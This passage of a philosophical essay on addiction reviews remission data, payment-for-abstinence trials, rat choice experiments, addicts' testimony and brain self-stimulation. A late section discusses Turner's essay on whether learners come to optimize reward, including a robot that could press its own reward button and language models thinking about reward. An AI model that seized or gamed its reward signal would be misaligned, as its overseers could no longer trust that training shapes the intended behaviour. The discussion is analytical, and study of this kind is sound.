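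Other US surveys found similarly high remission from drug dependence, at 76% in the early 1990s and 83% in 2001–2003. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* reports a later national survey in Canada, in which 72% of people with a history of cannabis dependence were in remission. Most people also seem to recover without professional help. Only 16% of currently dependent people in the large US survey were in treatment, even counting self-help groups and religious counselling.

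The people most likely to quit were married, had more education and income, and had fewer other psychiatric problems. Those who quit give money, the law and their families as reasons. Heyman argues that these considerations are behind any major decision, and that they don't cure diseases such as Alzheimer's or cancer.

The best-known case is the American soldiers who became dependent on opiates in Vietnam. Lee Robins and colleagues followed them after they came home and checked their reports with urine or hair tests. They found 95% in remission after one year, 88% after three years and 96% after 24 years. These men had left a war and returned to families and jobs, so the result supports the idea that drug use depends heavily on circumstances. It doesn't show that someone can quit as easily when nothing else in their life changes.

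### Did only the milder cases quit?

Critics reply that the people who quit may not have been severely addicted. The definitions in the later US surveys allow for this, because someone who went from three symptoms to two counted as being in remission from dependence. An earlier survey required a year with no symptoms, and found only 57% in remission. That survey also included people with the less severe diagnosis of drug abuse, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those of the later surveys.

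The Vietnam study supports the same conclusion. Of the soldiers who were dependent when they left Vietnam, 6% had been in treatment. Nearly 70% of them relapsed within a year, compared with under 12% of the others. Treatment may not have helped, but the men who sought it probably had worse problems to begin with. Clinicians who see mostly such patients could reasonably conclude that addiction is a chronic disease.

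Robinson and Berridge suggest that many people who stop by their thirties or forties never developed strong incentive sensitization. This is plausible, but it becomes circular if the only sign that someone was sensitized is that they failed to quit. Heyman makes a similar complaint about critics who said that the veterans were never really addicted. To test this, researchers would have to measure people's reactions to drug cues first and then see who stops.

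Surveys can also miss people who are in prison, homeless or dead. Heyman estimates how much this could change the remission rate. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 people with a history of dependence are in remission, and that the survey missed another 25, none of whom had quit. The true rate would be 80/125, or 64%. For the rate to be 20%, the survey would have to have missed 300 people, none of whom had quit, for every 100 it found. Surveys are very unlikely to have missed that many. But the table doesn't include opioids, and the US surveys predate the spread of illicit fentanyl, which has made people much more likely to die before they have had time to quit.

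Heyman also argues that people who quit early and people who quit late have the same condition. The proportion of still-dependent people who recover each year stays roughly constant, at about 16% for cocaine, however long they have been dependent. If one group quit easily and another hardly ever quit, the easy quitters would recover first and the yearly rate would fall. Heyman also infers from the constant rate that continued drug use doesn't make quitting harder once someone is dependent, which is a problem for theories in which the drug keeps changing the brain.

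The argument is weakened by Heyman's analysis, which shows that cocaine users recovered at different rates. Half the white users had remitted after about three years, but it took about eight years for half the Black users to do so. Combining these groups should produce a remission rate that falls over time, yet a constant rate fits the combined data well. The data may therefore be too imprecise to reveal other mixtures, such as one of mild and severe cases. The rate could also stay constant if each person became more likely to quit with age, but this was offset because those still addicted were increasingly the ones who find quitting hardest.

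Even accurate remission rates can't settle whether addiction is compulsive, because a motivational compulsion can give way when a person has a strong enough reason to quit or encounters fewer drug cues. Four years is also a long time to keep making a choice one regrets, and half the people dependent on cocaine were still dependent after that long.

### Paying people not to use drugs

Paying people to abstain tests more directly whether they respond to incentives. In contingency management, a clinic gives patients money, vouchers or prizes when a urine test shows that they haven't taken a drug. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* reviews 22 studies of its effect on stimulant use in patients taking medication for opioid addiction. In 18 of them, the payments produced significantly more abstinence.

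The combined effect size was 0.70, which means that about 76% of the paid patients did better than the average patient in the comparison groups. It doesn't mean that 76% stopped using stimulants. In more than 30 years of randomized trials, payment has been the only treatment that reliably increased abstinence from stimulants.

Results for opioids are less consistent. The same review found an effect size of 0.58 for illicit opioids. However, *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction* (Ainscough, McNeill and colleagues, 2017) found that payment reduced cocaine and tobacco use but found no evidence that it reduced use of non-prescribed opiates.

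Modest payments for abstinence work even on people who already risk losing their health or their families. Ainslie and Heyman can easily explain this, because the payment is certain and comes soon after the abstinence, while the health benefits are slow and uncertain. In line with this, *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* cites a meta-analysis in which immediate rewards worked better than delayed ones. Becker and Murphy could reply that the money is enough to sway people who were already close to quitting.

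The success of payment shows that these patients could abstain when given enough incentive. It doesn't show that they could have abstained without the payment, so it is also consistent with motivational compulsion.

Critics often add that the effects fade when the payments stop, and the evidence is mixed. One meta-analysis found larger effects in shorter treatments, which could be a sign of fading, but it compared different trials rather than the same patients over time. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites a more recent meta-analysis in which patients were more likely to be abstinent a year after payment-based treatment than after other treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a trial in which 12 weeks of payments for avoiding cocaine had a benefit over 18 months of follow-up.

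Results for smoking are also mixed. *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in low-income smokers* cites a study in which payments of up to $750 raised the share of people who had quit after 12 months from 5.0% to 14.7%. It also cites a meta-analysis that found no lasting effect, but half the programmes in that analysis offered $120 or less. Even in the successful study, about 85% of those offered payment had not quit.

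If drug use returns when payments for abstinence stop, this suggests that the payments outweighed the drug's appeal for a while without reducing it. The return would not be evidence of compulsion, just as most people would stop going to work if their employer stopped paying them, without their leisure being compulsive.

### Cocaine or something else

In a 2000 laboratory experiment, Carl Hart and colleagues let experienced cocaine users choose repeatedly between a dose of smoked cocaine and either five dollars in cash or a voucher worth the same amount. The users often turned cocaine down, and did so more often for cash than for vouchers.

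Cocaine users in a laboratory gave up cocaine for five dollars, which they would not have done if their craving were irresistible. But they were away from their usual surroundings, and they could later spend the money on anything, including cocaine. Their choice of money over cocaine at that moment does not show that they preferred a life without cocaine.

Experiments on rats go further, because researchers can control the animals' whole history with the drug. In the older experiments that Pickard's title alludes to, a rat lived alone in a cage with little to do except press a lever for cocaine, and some rats kept pressing until they died. These results encouraged the view that cocaine overrides everything else, but Pickard asks what anyone would do in that cage.

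In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats one alternative to cocaine. Pressing one lever delivered cocaine into a vein, and pressing the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices in which taking one reward meant forgoing the other. Of the rats offered both rewards, 94% preferred saccharin.

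The researchers tried several ways to reverse this preference:

- **Dose:** raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, made no difference.
- **Delay:** the rats still preferred saccharin when it came up to 18 seconds after the press, although cocaine took effect in about 6 seconds.
- **Effort:** when both rewards cost eight presses instead of two, the preference for saccharin grew stronger.
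- **History:** 24 rats had first learned to prefer the cocaine lever when the other lever delivered nothing. Nearly all of them switched once it delivered saccharin.

Lenoir and colleagues also tested 11 rats that had been able to take cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks. Their daily intake had risen from about 7 to 26 milligrams, and researchers often treat such an increase as a sign of addiction. None preferred cocaine when they could have saccharin instead.

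This is strong evidence that heavy cocaine use alone doesn't make rats put cocaine first, but weaker evidence about the minority that may resemble addicted people. Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues found that 17% of rats developed all three of the addiction-like behaviours they measured. If the same proportion would choose cocaine over saccharin, a group of 11 rats would still include none of them about 13% of the time (0.83¹¹).

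The experiment also doesn't show that the rats chose saccharin freely, because a preference test measures which reward an animal prefers, not the kind of desire behind the preference. Lenoir and colleagues conclude that sweet tastes may themselves be addictive, because rats and people evolved where intense sweetness was rare. Saccharin gave the rats no energy, so they may have chosen it over cocaine only because they craved it more.

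Company may be a better comparison for what people stand to lose through addiction. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug (methamphetamine or heroin) and a short time with another rat. The rats, including those that had scored high on tests of addiction-like behaviour, overwhelmingly chose company. They went back to the drug when the researchers delayed the company or punished them for choosing it.

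That reversal is probably the most useful result for understanding people. The rats could have company at once by pressing a lever. A person who stops taking heroin may wait months for a job and years for their family's trust, and may get neither. They have alternatives to the drug, but these are much more like the delayed and punished ones that the rats turned down.

### What the choice accounts change

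These findings further weaken the part of claim 1 that says drug use does not depend on how good the drug is, because they show that use depends on what the drug offers compared with the available alternatives. Sensitized "wanting" could still contribute to the drug's appeal in that comparison, and none of these experiments measured it separately.

The findings also count against any version of claim 2 in which addicted people can't respond to reasons. They don't refute the weaker version, in which a desire persists against people's judgment and repeatedly leads them to abandon their plan to quit. Ainslie's account suggests how ordinary discounting could have the same result without an abnormal desire. So an addicted person's trouble may lie in the desire, in how they weigh delayed rewards, or in how poor their alternatives are, and each calls for a different remedy.

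Economists commonly infer what people value from what they choose. But the person in the discounting example chooses to abstain when Friday is ten days away and chooses the drug when Friday comes, and neither choice shows which one the person would endorse on reflection. Becker and Murphy avoid this problem by assuming that preferences are consistent over time. When a person's preferences are inconsistent, evidence that addiction involves choice doesn't settle claim 3.

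## What addicted people say they want

Claim 3, that addicted people use drugs against their values, depends largely on what they say, because choices that conflict over time can't show by themselves what a person values. Their accounts vary widely, and they may have reasons not to be fully honest or may not know why they use.

### Desires about desires

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) gave philosophers a standard way to describe these differences. Wanting heroin is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want it is a second-order desire because it is about another desire. A second-order volition is the narrower case in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who wants to feel a craving for heroin in order to understand patients better, without wanting to act on it, has a second-order desire but not a second-order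 volition.

Frankfurt's theory distinguishes three people who might have the same craving:

- **The unwilling addict** craves the drug but wants the desire to abstain to win.
- **The willing addict** wants to be moved by the craving. If it faded, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, this person would do whatever was necessary to get it back.
- **The wanton** may want the drug and also want to avoid it, but, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, has no preference about which desire wins.

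On an ordinary day, the unwilling addict, the willing addict and the wanton might all take the same dose. Offering them a pill that removes the craving would help to tell them apart. The unwilling addict would want it, the willing addict would refuse it, and the wanton would have no opinion about losing the craving itself.

Claim 3 fits the unwilling addict best. But according to University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy*, the philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu doubt that we can tell whether real people are like this, because we don't know whether an addicted person values anything more than satisfying the addictive desire.

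### Swearing off at dawn

In the 2011 chapter *What Is It Like to Be an Addict?*, the philosopher Owen Flanagan describes his own life, which was close to the unwilling addict's. He was addicted to alcohol and to benzodiazepines, a family of prescription sedatives. He took benzodiazepines every day for 20 years. He stopped drinking many times, once for seven years.

Near the end, Flanagan would wake at about 6:15, swear that yesterday had been the last time, make coffee and try to keep his resolution. By 6:56 he was in his car, and at 7:00 he was buying four or five large bottles of beer. He says this happened every time. He had meant it when he told himself, his family and his clinicians that he wanted to stop.

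Flanagan (2013), in *The shame of addiction*, adds that many addicted people report making and breaking a resolution not to use at virtually the same instant. If that is accurate, they use the drug while still resolved not to, without first deciding that it is worth it after all.

Flanagan's resolution is good evidence for claim 3, because he made it alone in his kitchen, where he had nobody to impress. But he also remarks that swearing off alcohol was convenient in the morning, because he had always run out by then.

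The morning beer broke his resolution, but it also gave him things he cared about. It protected him from withdrawal, which could cause a seizure because his body was so dependent on alcohol, and such seizures can kill. The first drink also relieved his self-loathing for perhaps a minute, and he loved that minute. He still had enough control to put off vodka until after he had taught his class.

Flanagan doesn't seem sure whether to call what he did a choice. He writes that he knew he could lose his work and the people he loved, then corrects himself: "And I'd still choose to use. Well, I'd use." Other addicted people he knows speak of "physical compulsion", which he illustrates with "the car turns into the liquor store, you do not".

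Chandra Sripada has proposed a way people could break a resolution without changing their minds, which Pickard (2024) adopts in *Craving for drugs*. To keep a resolution, people have to monitor what they are doing, pay attention to the temptation, reason about it and revise their course. Any of these steps can go wrong, so someone who repeats them many times a day will eventually make a mistake. Such a lapse would be a clear case of drug use against the person's values. But random mistakes explain an occasional lapse much better than they explain a man who fails every morning.

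Behaviour can also back up what people say. Holton and Berridge point out that people who preferred being addicted would be unlikely to put themselves through withdrawal. Going through it therefore supports people's testimony that they don't want to be addicted, unless they did so only because they were in jail or had run out of money. Yet people who have been through withdrawal, and know first-hand what addiction is like, are much more likely to take up the drug than people who have never used it.

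An unwanted craving is weaker evidence for claim 3 than unwanted use. Pickard quotes the Danish writer Tove Ditlevsen, who looked into a pharmacy window while recovering from opioid addiction and felt a longing for pills growing inside her "like rot in a tree". In *Substance use recovery needs among college students seeking recovery services*, one student reported still craving Percocet, an opioid painkiller, after seven months without using. Both clearly had a desire they didn't welcome, but someone who resists such a desire has not acted against their values.

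### People who stand by their drug use, and people who give up

Other people resemble the willing addict. Keith Richards, for example, defended his heroin use as good for his work and relationships. The interviewee who said "I love using" comes close, but had come to reject using as a whole because they objected to everything that came with the drug.

Flanagan's (2025) book, which shares the chapter's title, combines testimony like his own with the science of addiction. According to Akst's (2025) review, *How Freedom Lovers Can Reckon with Addicts and Addiction*, the book distinguishes resigned addicts from willing and unwilling ones. Resigned addicts wanted to quit, failed and stopped trying. Akst describes a European charity that gives such people six pints of beer spread over the day and helps them find paid work.

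A drinker who has given up on quitting no longer has a resolution to break. They may still think a sober life would be better, in which case their drinking conflicts with their values even though they plan to continue. Or they may have stopped caring about a life they no longer expect to have. An interviewer who asks only "Do you want to quit?" would get a "no" in both cases.

Some people are ambivalent. Pickard quotes the writer Cheryl Strayed, who took heroin after her mother's sudden death and says it removed all her hurt. Strayed remembers the drug as someone she loved intensely, "a person I know I must live without". She regards the relief as a real good but still thinks she has to give it up. Being free of that pain was surely one of her values, so heroin did not simply go against them.

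On the day his first child was born, Flanagan thought that it was the most amazing day of his life and that it was interfering with his drinking. He reports that when he told this to a room of addicted people, they all understood. His desire to drink competed with something he loved, but he doesn't say that he wanted to be rid of the desire at that moment.

These accounts don't show how common each attitude is. Flanagan treats willing addicts as a minority. In the 2013 paper, he suggests that addicted people without shame tend to be in unusual circumstances, such as being rich enough to use drugs with impunity or having no good life available to them. But he credits Alcoholics Anonymous with his own recovery, and people who are content with their drinking have little reason to go to its meetings, so he may have met few of them there.

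Researchers who recruit from clinics have the same problem, since most of the currently dependent people in the large US survey were not in treatment. These people may include many who use against their own wishes but can't get help, and many who don't think they need it.

### Changing one's mind and regretting it

People can also break a resolution by deciding, for a while, that it no longer matters. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Substance Use Disorders?* reports interviews with people in treatment, many of whom worried that their cravings were unpredictable. One feared that after a bad enough day they might say "just screw it and go get a drink", and then end up back where they had been, or worse off.

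If that happened, this person would not be drinking against their judgment at the time. They might want the desire for a drink to win, which would make them a willing addict for the evening. Drinking would still conflict with what they had valued that morning and would value again the next day. Levy argues that addiction is a disorder of belief and thinks such shifts of judgment are central to it.

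The difference from Flanagan's case matters for claim 3, but it is hard to detect because people usually describe a lapse afterwards, when they regret it. Someone who thought "I deserve this" in the evening may report the next morning that they drank even though they knew better. Someone who did know better may later invent a justification, because having had a reason is less embarrassing.

Mood makes this harder still. Pickard cites a study by Epstein and colleagues in which people who used both cocaine and heroin craved and used cocaine more when they were in a good mood or had good news, and heroin more when they were sad or angry. So a person's answer to "Do you want heroin?" probably depends on their mood when asked. Researchers could learn more by asking people three times whether the drug seems worth it: that morning, just before they take it, and the next day. Answering "no" all three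 times and still taking the drug would be much better evidence for claim 3 than expressing regret only afterwards.

### When the drug is part of who someone is

Pickard also discusses people for whom using drugs has become part of their identity. In the Overthink podcast interview, Pickard quotes "Jake", a patient of the physician Gabor Maté. Jake had used cocaine for 15 years and said, "I care more about the dope than my loved ones or anything else." He also said he didn't know who to be without it.

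Pickard explains in an excerpt from the 2026 book how identifying as an addict could keep someone using. People who value belonging to a group tend to do what its members are expected to do, partly because they fear rejection. Addicts are expected to use drugs, even self-destructively. Someone with this identity who quit would therefore lose the drug's effects and might also lose their friends, their daily routine and their idea of who they are.

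Most of the evidence for this comes from people who quit. The psychologist Robert West asked chronic smokers who had stopped that week whether they considered themselves smokers or ex-smokers, and half said ex-smokers. Six months later, half of those who had said "ex-smoker" were still not smoking, while everyone who had said "smoker" had started again.

West's study was informal, and the people who called themselves ex-smokers may have been less dependent or more determined from the start. Larger studies also link a non-addict identity with staying abstinent. But even if thinking of themselves as ex-smokers helps people quit, it doesn't follow that thinking of themselves as addicts keeps people using. Pickard presents this second claim as a hypothesis.

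A person's identity can also explain why they still long for a drug after withdrawal ends. In a study of homeless drug users by the ethnographers Philippe Bourgois and Jeff Schonberg, a man called Hank compares heroin to running into a childhood friend on the street. Pickard calls this kind of desire attachment-based craving. Someone with this attachment to heroin may not be satisfied by a replacement that relieves the same pain, just as a new acquaintance doesn't replace an old friend.

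Pickard distinguishes Jake from people who are in denial about their values. Someone in denial might insist that using drugs is worth losing their family when, by their own standards, it isn't. In Pickard's view, Jake knows what he values, but his values are bad for him. This seems right, judging by the words quoted, and it means that Jake is not a case for claim 3, because his drug use, though it may be bad for him, agrees with what he says he cares about most.

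A theorist who believes claim 3 could say that anyone who defends their drug use is in denial, and a theorist who rejects it could say that anyone who regrets their use is making excuses. No testimony would then count against either of them. Denial is a real possibility, since 25.2% of participants in *Insights from individuals successfully recovered from cannabis use disorder* credited their recovery to overcoming denial or self-deception. But they were looking back after they had come to see cannabis as a problem. Someone who still enjoys cannabis, and whose life is going well, might describe similar use differently.

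### Working for a drug they took for a placebo

People may also be sincere but wrong about what drives them. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which Fischman let cocaine users press either of two buttons for an intravenous infusion. One button delivered cocaine, and the other delivered a different dose or saline. On one day the choice was between saline and a very low dose of cocaine. The users felt no pleasure or arousal from this dose, and the researchers detected no effect on the heart or circulation.

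The users said both buttons were worthless and delivered only saline. They often insisted they were trying both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Lamb and colleagues found something similar in opioid users, who worked for a very low dose of morphine while saying that it had no effect and was a placebo. They did not work for the actual placebo, so they weren't pressing just to pass the time.

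Robinson and Berridge interpret these results as "wanting" without any conscious desire for the drug. Alternatively, the dose might have reinforced the pressing directly, without giving the users a motive they could have noticed. On either reading, the users couldn't tell what was steering their choices, and Fischman's users were even wrong about what those choices were.

However, these doses were too small to feel, and the users gave up almost nothing by choosing one button over the other. Someone who borrows money and crosses town to buy heroin knows they are seeking the drug. The users were also mistaken about what influenced them, not about what they cared about. For example, a parent who is wrong about why they drink may still be right that they want to be a good parent.

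The experiments therefore cast doubt on people's explanations of their behaviour, including "I drink because it helps me write" as much as "I drink because I can't help it". They cast less doubt on "I want to stop", which reports what a person wants without explaining what they do.

Reports of craving can also depend on what people believe they have taken. Pickard cites a study by Gu and colleagues in which smokers said that a nicotine cigarette satisfied their craving only if they believed it contained nicotine. Such reports are still somewhat informative. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which each one-unit increase in measures of craving and responses to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse.

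It helps to ask what people mean by the word. Bergeria and colleagues, whose study Pickard describes, asked 39 people with opioid use disorder what they meant when they said they were craving opioids. The researchers sorted the answers into eight kinds:

- getting relief from suffering
- getting high
- having thoughts that get in the way
- having a need
- feeling withdrawal symptoms
- wanting to use
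- lacking control over use
- relieving pain

No type of answer was common to all 39 people. A person who says "I used because of a craving" could therefore mean that they lost control, or that their back hurt. Only a loss of control would suggest that they used against their values.

### What people learn to say

The answers in that study also varied with how long people had been in treatment. People who stay in treatment may have different problems from people who don't, but treatment also teaches them a way of talking about themselves. Nearly all the people interviewed for the deep brain stimulation study saw addiction as a long-term disease, and they often repeated lessons from 12-step programmes, such as that they could not stay abstinent alone. *Narrating the journey of sustained recovery from substance use disorder*, a small South African study, concludes that sustained recovery involves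 accepting addiction as a disease that needs lifelong maintenance, or adopting a new identity based on faith. The researchers found participants through gatekeepers, who may have favoured people with that kind of story.

Flanagan acknowledges this influence. He isn't sure that "once an addict, always an addict", but he chooses to believe it because it seems useful or at least harmless. He also says that, according to professionals and friends, his life depends on keeping the memory of his addiction vivid. That is a sensible way to stay sober, but it gives him a reason to remember the worst mornings best. He may also have forgotten some of what happened, since he writes of two lost days in Nice and says that some of the sedatives he took made him forgetful.

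Stigma and the law could lead people to describe themselves as helpless. Pickard notes that an irresistible craving would provide a general excuse for wrongs connected with drug use. A defendant who tells a judge "I couldn't stop" may be telling the truth, but would have a reason to say it even if it were false. Stigma can also have the opposite effect, since someone who fears being called an addict may deny having a problem.

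But much of the testimony is not self-serving. Flanagan reports shame and holds himself responsible for his lapses, and according to Akst's review, many other addicted people also say that having a disease doesn't make them blameless. People who mainly wanted an excuse would be unlikely to say this.

A small piece of evidence also suggests that treatment does not reshape everything people say. *Strategies to maintain recovery from alcohol problems during the COVID-19 pandemic* compared Americans who had recovered with treatment, with other kinds of assistance, or independently. If treatment taught people that they were powerless, we might expect the treated group to mention willpower less. Between 4% and 6% of each group mentioned it, with no significant difference (p = 0.19). But so few people mentioned it that the survey could easily have missed a difference, and people who recover independently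 have probably heard the same slogans as those who were treated.

### Whether the sober voice is the true one

Suppose a man who has drunk for years says every morning that he wants to stop, and every evening that he wants a drink and that the morning's worries were overblown. Treating the morning statements as what he really values is a decision about which statements to count, and it doesn't show that the evening statements are any less his own. The definition of professed values favors the morning statements, because it covers what a person says on reflection, and people reflect better when they are calm.

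Frankfurt's theory doesn't settle the matter either. The man's wish to be free of his craving is a desire about a desire, but it is still a desire, and he may have picked it up from his family or his clinic. Watson raised this objection to Frankfurt and proposed looking to people's values instead of their higher-order desires. That helps when a person's values are steady, but if they change within a day, we still have to choose between the earlier and later ones.

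Most people probably side with what an addicted person says when sober partly because they approve of it. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* reports a series of experiments in which 3,620 participants read short descriptions of people who had become addicted. US participants judged such a person to be closer to "a completely different person" than to the same person as before, mainly because they thought the person's moral character had got worse and so had moved away from a good true self.

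Saying that a drug user's resolution to quit expresses their true self, and that their desire for the drug does not, is a moral judgment about them rather than a discovery about which desires are theirs. We judge the same pattern differently when we disapprove of the resolution. Someone brought up to think that dancing is sinful might vow every Sunday never to dance again, and then dance happily every Friday. Few of us would say that the vow expresses the person's true self and that the desire to dance is alien to them.

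Believing in a sober true self may still help people recover. Satel (2025), in *‘What Is It Like to Be an Addict?’ Review*, reports that Flanagan credits compassionate people, including his psychiatrist, with reminding him that he had been "a bona fide person before I was an addicted person". The reminder could be good for a patient even if there is no fact about which of his voices was the real one.

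What people say they want during a craving often lasts only a short time, concerns a single dose, and leaves out most of their lives. But they may also know something then that they forget when sober. Flanagan's first drink, at 12, released him from a fear he may not have known he had. A calm person planning to quit can easily underestimate how bad such a fear will be when it returns.

When an addicted person says conflicting things about what they want, we need a further reason to favor one of them. A stated wish is more likely to reflect what the person values if they express it in different moods and settings, including ones where they gain nothing by saying it, and if they act on it when they can, for example by arranging in advance to make the drug hard to get. It also helps if they still hold the view after honestly considering what the drug does for them. If a wish to quit meets these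 conditions, we have good reason to think it reflects the person's values, and the same is true of a considered wish to carry on.

By that standard, claim 3 is well supported for people like Flanagan, and for the interviewee who disliked the drug and always wanted to quit, if their wish to stop was as steady as they say. For ambivalent people, the drug serves some of their values and damages others. For people who change their minds in the moment, it conflicts with what they value before and after that moment. Someone who defends their use after weighing its costs, or who now cares about the drug above everything else, is not using it against their values, even if it is ruining their life.

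## Whether the addicted person is pursuing reward

Claim 3 looks true of someone like Flanagan, who broke a sincere resolution every morning. Claim 4 adds that such a person pursues reward instead. This needs its own argument, because people also act against their values out of love, anger or fear, and we don't usually conclude that they were pursuing a signal in their own brains.

### What reward does to a learner

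Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued against this kind of conclusion in a 2022 essay. The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without the task done to getting the task done without reward. An agent can meet this definition without any explicit idea of reward.

Suppose someone eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, a process called credit assignment. Those thoughts were about seeing friends, the shop being nearby and lifting the slice. None was about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza, not to seek reward itself. If the person had also been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", reward would strengthen that thought too, and after enough repetitions the person might start to act for the sake of reward.

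Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot works out that if it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. Nothing in its training gives it a reason to want that. If it has come to care about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that trained itself to press buttons would stop tidying.

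Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. These algorithms pass the value of a rewarding situation back to the situations that lead to it. Suppose cocaine is worth 1,000 to a learner twenty steps away, and each step reduces that value by a tenth. The trip is then worth 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122, at the start, and the learner will set off unless something nearer is worth more. If reward were guaranteed to become a learner's goal, the learning process could lead anyone to cross the world for cocaine.

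Proofs that a learner will come to maximize reward don't show that people will, because they rely on conditions that real life doesn't meet. A learner that tried every action at least once, for example, would soon die. People never try most of the things they could do, and many refuse a drug because they foresee what it would do to their other values, as Udell argued about heroin.

The argument shows that reward doesn't have to become the goal. It is much less informative about people who have already taken the drug, such as Flanagan, who had his first drink at 12, because the drug's reward has already acted on them directly. Turner accepts that a learner that happens to press the button early in training will become more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button away until the learner can foresee the effects. The essay says parents should keep cocaine out of the crib for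 the same reason.

A 2023 note also limits the essay to algorithms that learn without a model of the world, whereas people often plan. Turner expects similar conclusions for many planners, but thinks the answer may depend on how much of a decision comes from searching through possible futures when it is made. Turner has since said that language models may differ, because they can have thoughts about reward before reward training starts.

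Even simple training can produce a learner that follows reward when its source changes. Suppose engineers train a network to choose between two levers, only one of which gives reward, and sometimes switch which one does. If the network receives a record of its recent rewards, it can learn to switch levers after a few failures, without further training. Similarly, a heroin user may change dealers when the heroin gets weaker. But neither case meets Turner's definition, because neither involves a choice between reward and the thing that normally brings it.

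### People who care about how they feel

Turner concedes that some people value reward for its own sake, and that many value it weakly. Given a choice between pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza, most people would probably take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. The essay treats people as the strongest remaining evidence that a learner can come to care about reward.

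Some AI researchers distinguish a weak drive to wirehead from a strong one. Someone with a weak drive wants more reward if nothing else is at stake, while someone with a strong drive would do anything to get it. A weak drive is hard to avoid, because people are often thinking of feeling good when something rewarding happens, and credit assignment then attaches value to that thought. But learning also attaches value to friends, food and work, so a strong drive should be rare.

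The brain may represent reward in a general form that an addicted person could pursue. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, report that very different pleasures activate surprisingly similar circuits, which suggests that the brain has a common currency, or shared measure of value, for them. But the brain could use this currency to compare options without making it a goal.

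The way addiction begins counts against the idea that addicted people have a strong drive for reward itself where others have a weak one. People become addicted to cocaine by using it, and most people who read about it feel little or no desire for it. Someone who pursued reward as such, and who believed what neuroscientists say about cocaine, should want it before the first dose.

Addicted people are also particular about what they take and when. In Epstein's study, people's mood affected whether they used cocaine or heroin. Someone who only wanted the largest reward might do the same, if mood changes how rewarding each drug is. But that person should have no attachment to a particular drug, and Hank was attached enough to heroin to compare it to a childhood friend.

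### The signal without the drug

Applied to addiction, Turner's test is whether the person would take the brain signal without the drug, and whether they would take the drug without the signal. The answers depend on which signal is meant. Turner admits not knowing how pleasure relates to the reward prediction error, but thinks the two are different.

If the reward signal is pleasure, some addicted people clearly take the drug without feeling any. The interviewee who always wanted to quit kept using after the pleasure had gone, and the cocaine users Fischman studied worked for doses they couldn't feel. But the interviewee who said "I love using" could be pursuing pleasure.

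If the signal is dopamine, the second question is hard to test. Blocking a person's dopamine weakens their "wanting", so they may turn the drug down, but this doesn't show that they wanted the dopamine itself. A brain injury might end a parent's love for a child, but nobody would infer that the parent had only ever wanted the brain activity behind the love. A fairer test would be to ask people, while the desire is intact, whether they would accept the drug without its usual effect on dopamine.

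Gu's study offers tentative evidence on the first question, since nicotine did not satisfy smokers who believed they hadn't received any. However, the belief may also have changed how their brains responded to the nicotine.

Direct brain stimulation is a better test, because it can provide a signal without any drug. Olds and Milner began this work with rats in the 1950s. When the pedal in a rat's box did nothing, the rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because the pedal was in the way, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current to certain parts of the brain, rats pressed it far more often.

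*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes how hard rats will work for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the reward system. They run uphill over hurdles, cross an electrified grid, and may press a lever for 24 hours or more until they drop from exhaustion. The paper also repeats an unpublished story about macaques that wouldn't let go of the device that triggered the current, so a mechanic at their air-force base eventually fitted a motor from an aeroplane's landing gear to pull it away.

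However, in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, as in Pascoli and Lüscher's experiment, some mice stimulated their own dopamine neurons less once doing so brought shocks. A reward optimizer might do the same if the shock counted as negative reward, so this doesn't show what the mice were pursuing.

The rats that worked to exhaustion did so for stimulation alone, without food or anything else useful, as a reward optimizer would. But a rat probably has no concept of a reward signal, and may simply find the lever irresistible. Some of the rats that sought out a shock rod never worked for the laser on its own, which shows that stimulation can make an object attractive without becoming a goal itself.

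It's also unclear whether the current feels good. Rats readily work for current to the hypothalamus, and it made some rats eat eagerly, but it didn't increase their "liking" of sweet tastes. If anything, they showed more signs of disgust.

### Patients with a button

Reports from people are few and hard to interpret. The best known concerns B-19, a 24-year-old patient of the psychiatrist Robert Heath in New Orleans. Heath was treating him for depression and also trying, abusively, to make him heterosexual. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended.

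Heath reported that the current gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth". In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Berridge emphasises that it made B-19 very sexually aroused. It did not bring him to orgasm, even after a thousand presses. He may have enjoyed the arousal, but the stimulation could also have made him want sex intensely while giving him little pleasure. Heath would have had trouble telling these apart, because his only measures of pleasure were what B-19 said and how often he pressed.

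For seventeen weeks, another patient, a man with narcolepsy, could stimulate several points in his own brain. *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* reports that his favourite button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The same button greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he also had a practical reason to press it. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two patients, likewise concludes that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

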